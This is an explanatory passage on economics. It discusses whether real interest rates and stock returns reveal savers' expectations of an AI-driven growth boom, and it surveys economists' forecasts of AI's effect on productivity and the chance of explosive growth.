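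If z is 1% and η is 1, expected growth of 2% implies a real interest rate of 3%. If savers became certain that growth would jump to 30% in eight years, average expected growth over the next ten years would be 7.6%, so the ten-year rate would rise to 8.6%. If they expected the jump in 20 years, the ten-year rate would not change, but the 30-year rate would rise to about 12%.

The tracker uses the yield on ten-year inflation-protected government bonds, which is elevated but within its historical range, so savers do not seem confident of a growth explosion within ten years. They could still think one possible. If they gave the eight-year scenario a 10% chance, the ten-year rate would rise by less than half a percentage point, because a safe bond is worth most to them if the boom never comes.

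Wachter and Wachter get a similar result from a full model. In their calibration, long-run growth averages about 7% a year but is so risky that the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point. The extra return that investors require on shares rises by about three percentage points, so the stock market might give a clearer signal than bonds.

Other influences on interest rates also weaken the test. Government borrowing and competition among companies for funds to build data centres can raise them. Workers who expected machines to take their jobs might save more, which would lower rates. A fear of human extinction would raise rates, because there would be little point in saving. A high rate alone would therefore not show whether savers expected a boom or a disaster. Savers may also be wrong about AI.

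### Economists' forecasts

Published forecasts differ widely. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells 2026), a Richmond Fed article, contrasts the view that very large gains are hard to derive from what current models do with the view of the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who sees the potential for "massive productivity gains". Acemoglu's forecast of less than 0.1 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year fits the first view. Moll and Imas's baseline of 4 to 5% growth is in between.

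Wachter and Wachter use technology companies' investment to infer how large a boom these companies expect, since the companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in line with that investment. The implied gain in American output by 2030 is between 5 and 58 percentage points on top of ordinary growth. The top of the range would mean about 12 extra points a year for four years. The estimate assumes the companies are right, but firms have overbuilt before, for example in railways and telecommunications.

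Forecasts that assume AI can do most human work are higher. Erdil and Besiroglu report that in 2021 Tom Davidson estimated a 30% chance of explosive growth this century, given sufficiently advanced AI. They put the chance at about 50% and call any estimate below 20% unreasonably low.

Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate depends on how strongly the objections tend to hold or fail together. They judge five of them "unlikely" to block explosive growth: regulation, fixed inputs, slow automation, unreliable AI and faulty statistics. If each had an independent 15% chance of blocking it, the chance that at least one would do so would be 56%. If all five held or failed together, the chance would be only 15%. Erdil and Besiroglu think the objections are linked, because more capable AI would make every bottleneck easier to get around, while disappointing AI would weaken the incentive to remove any of them.
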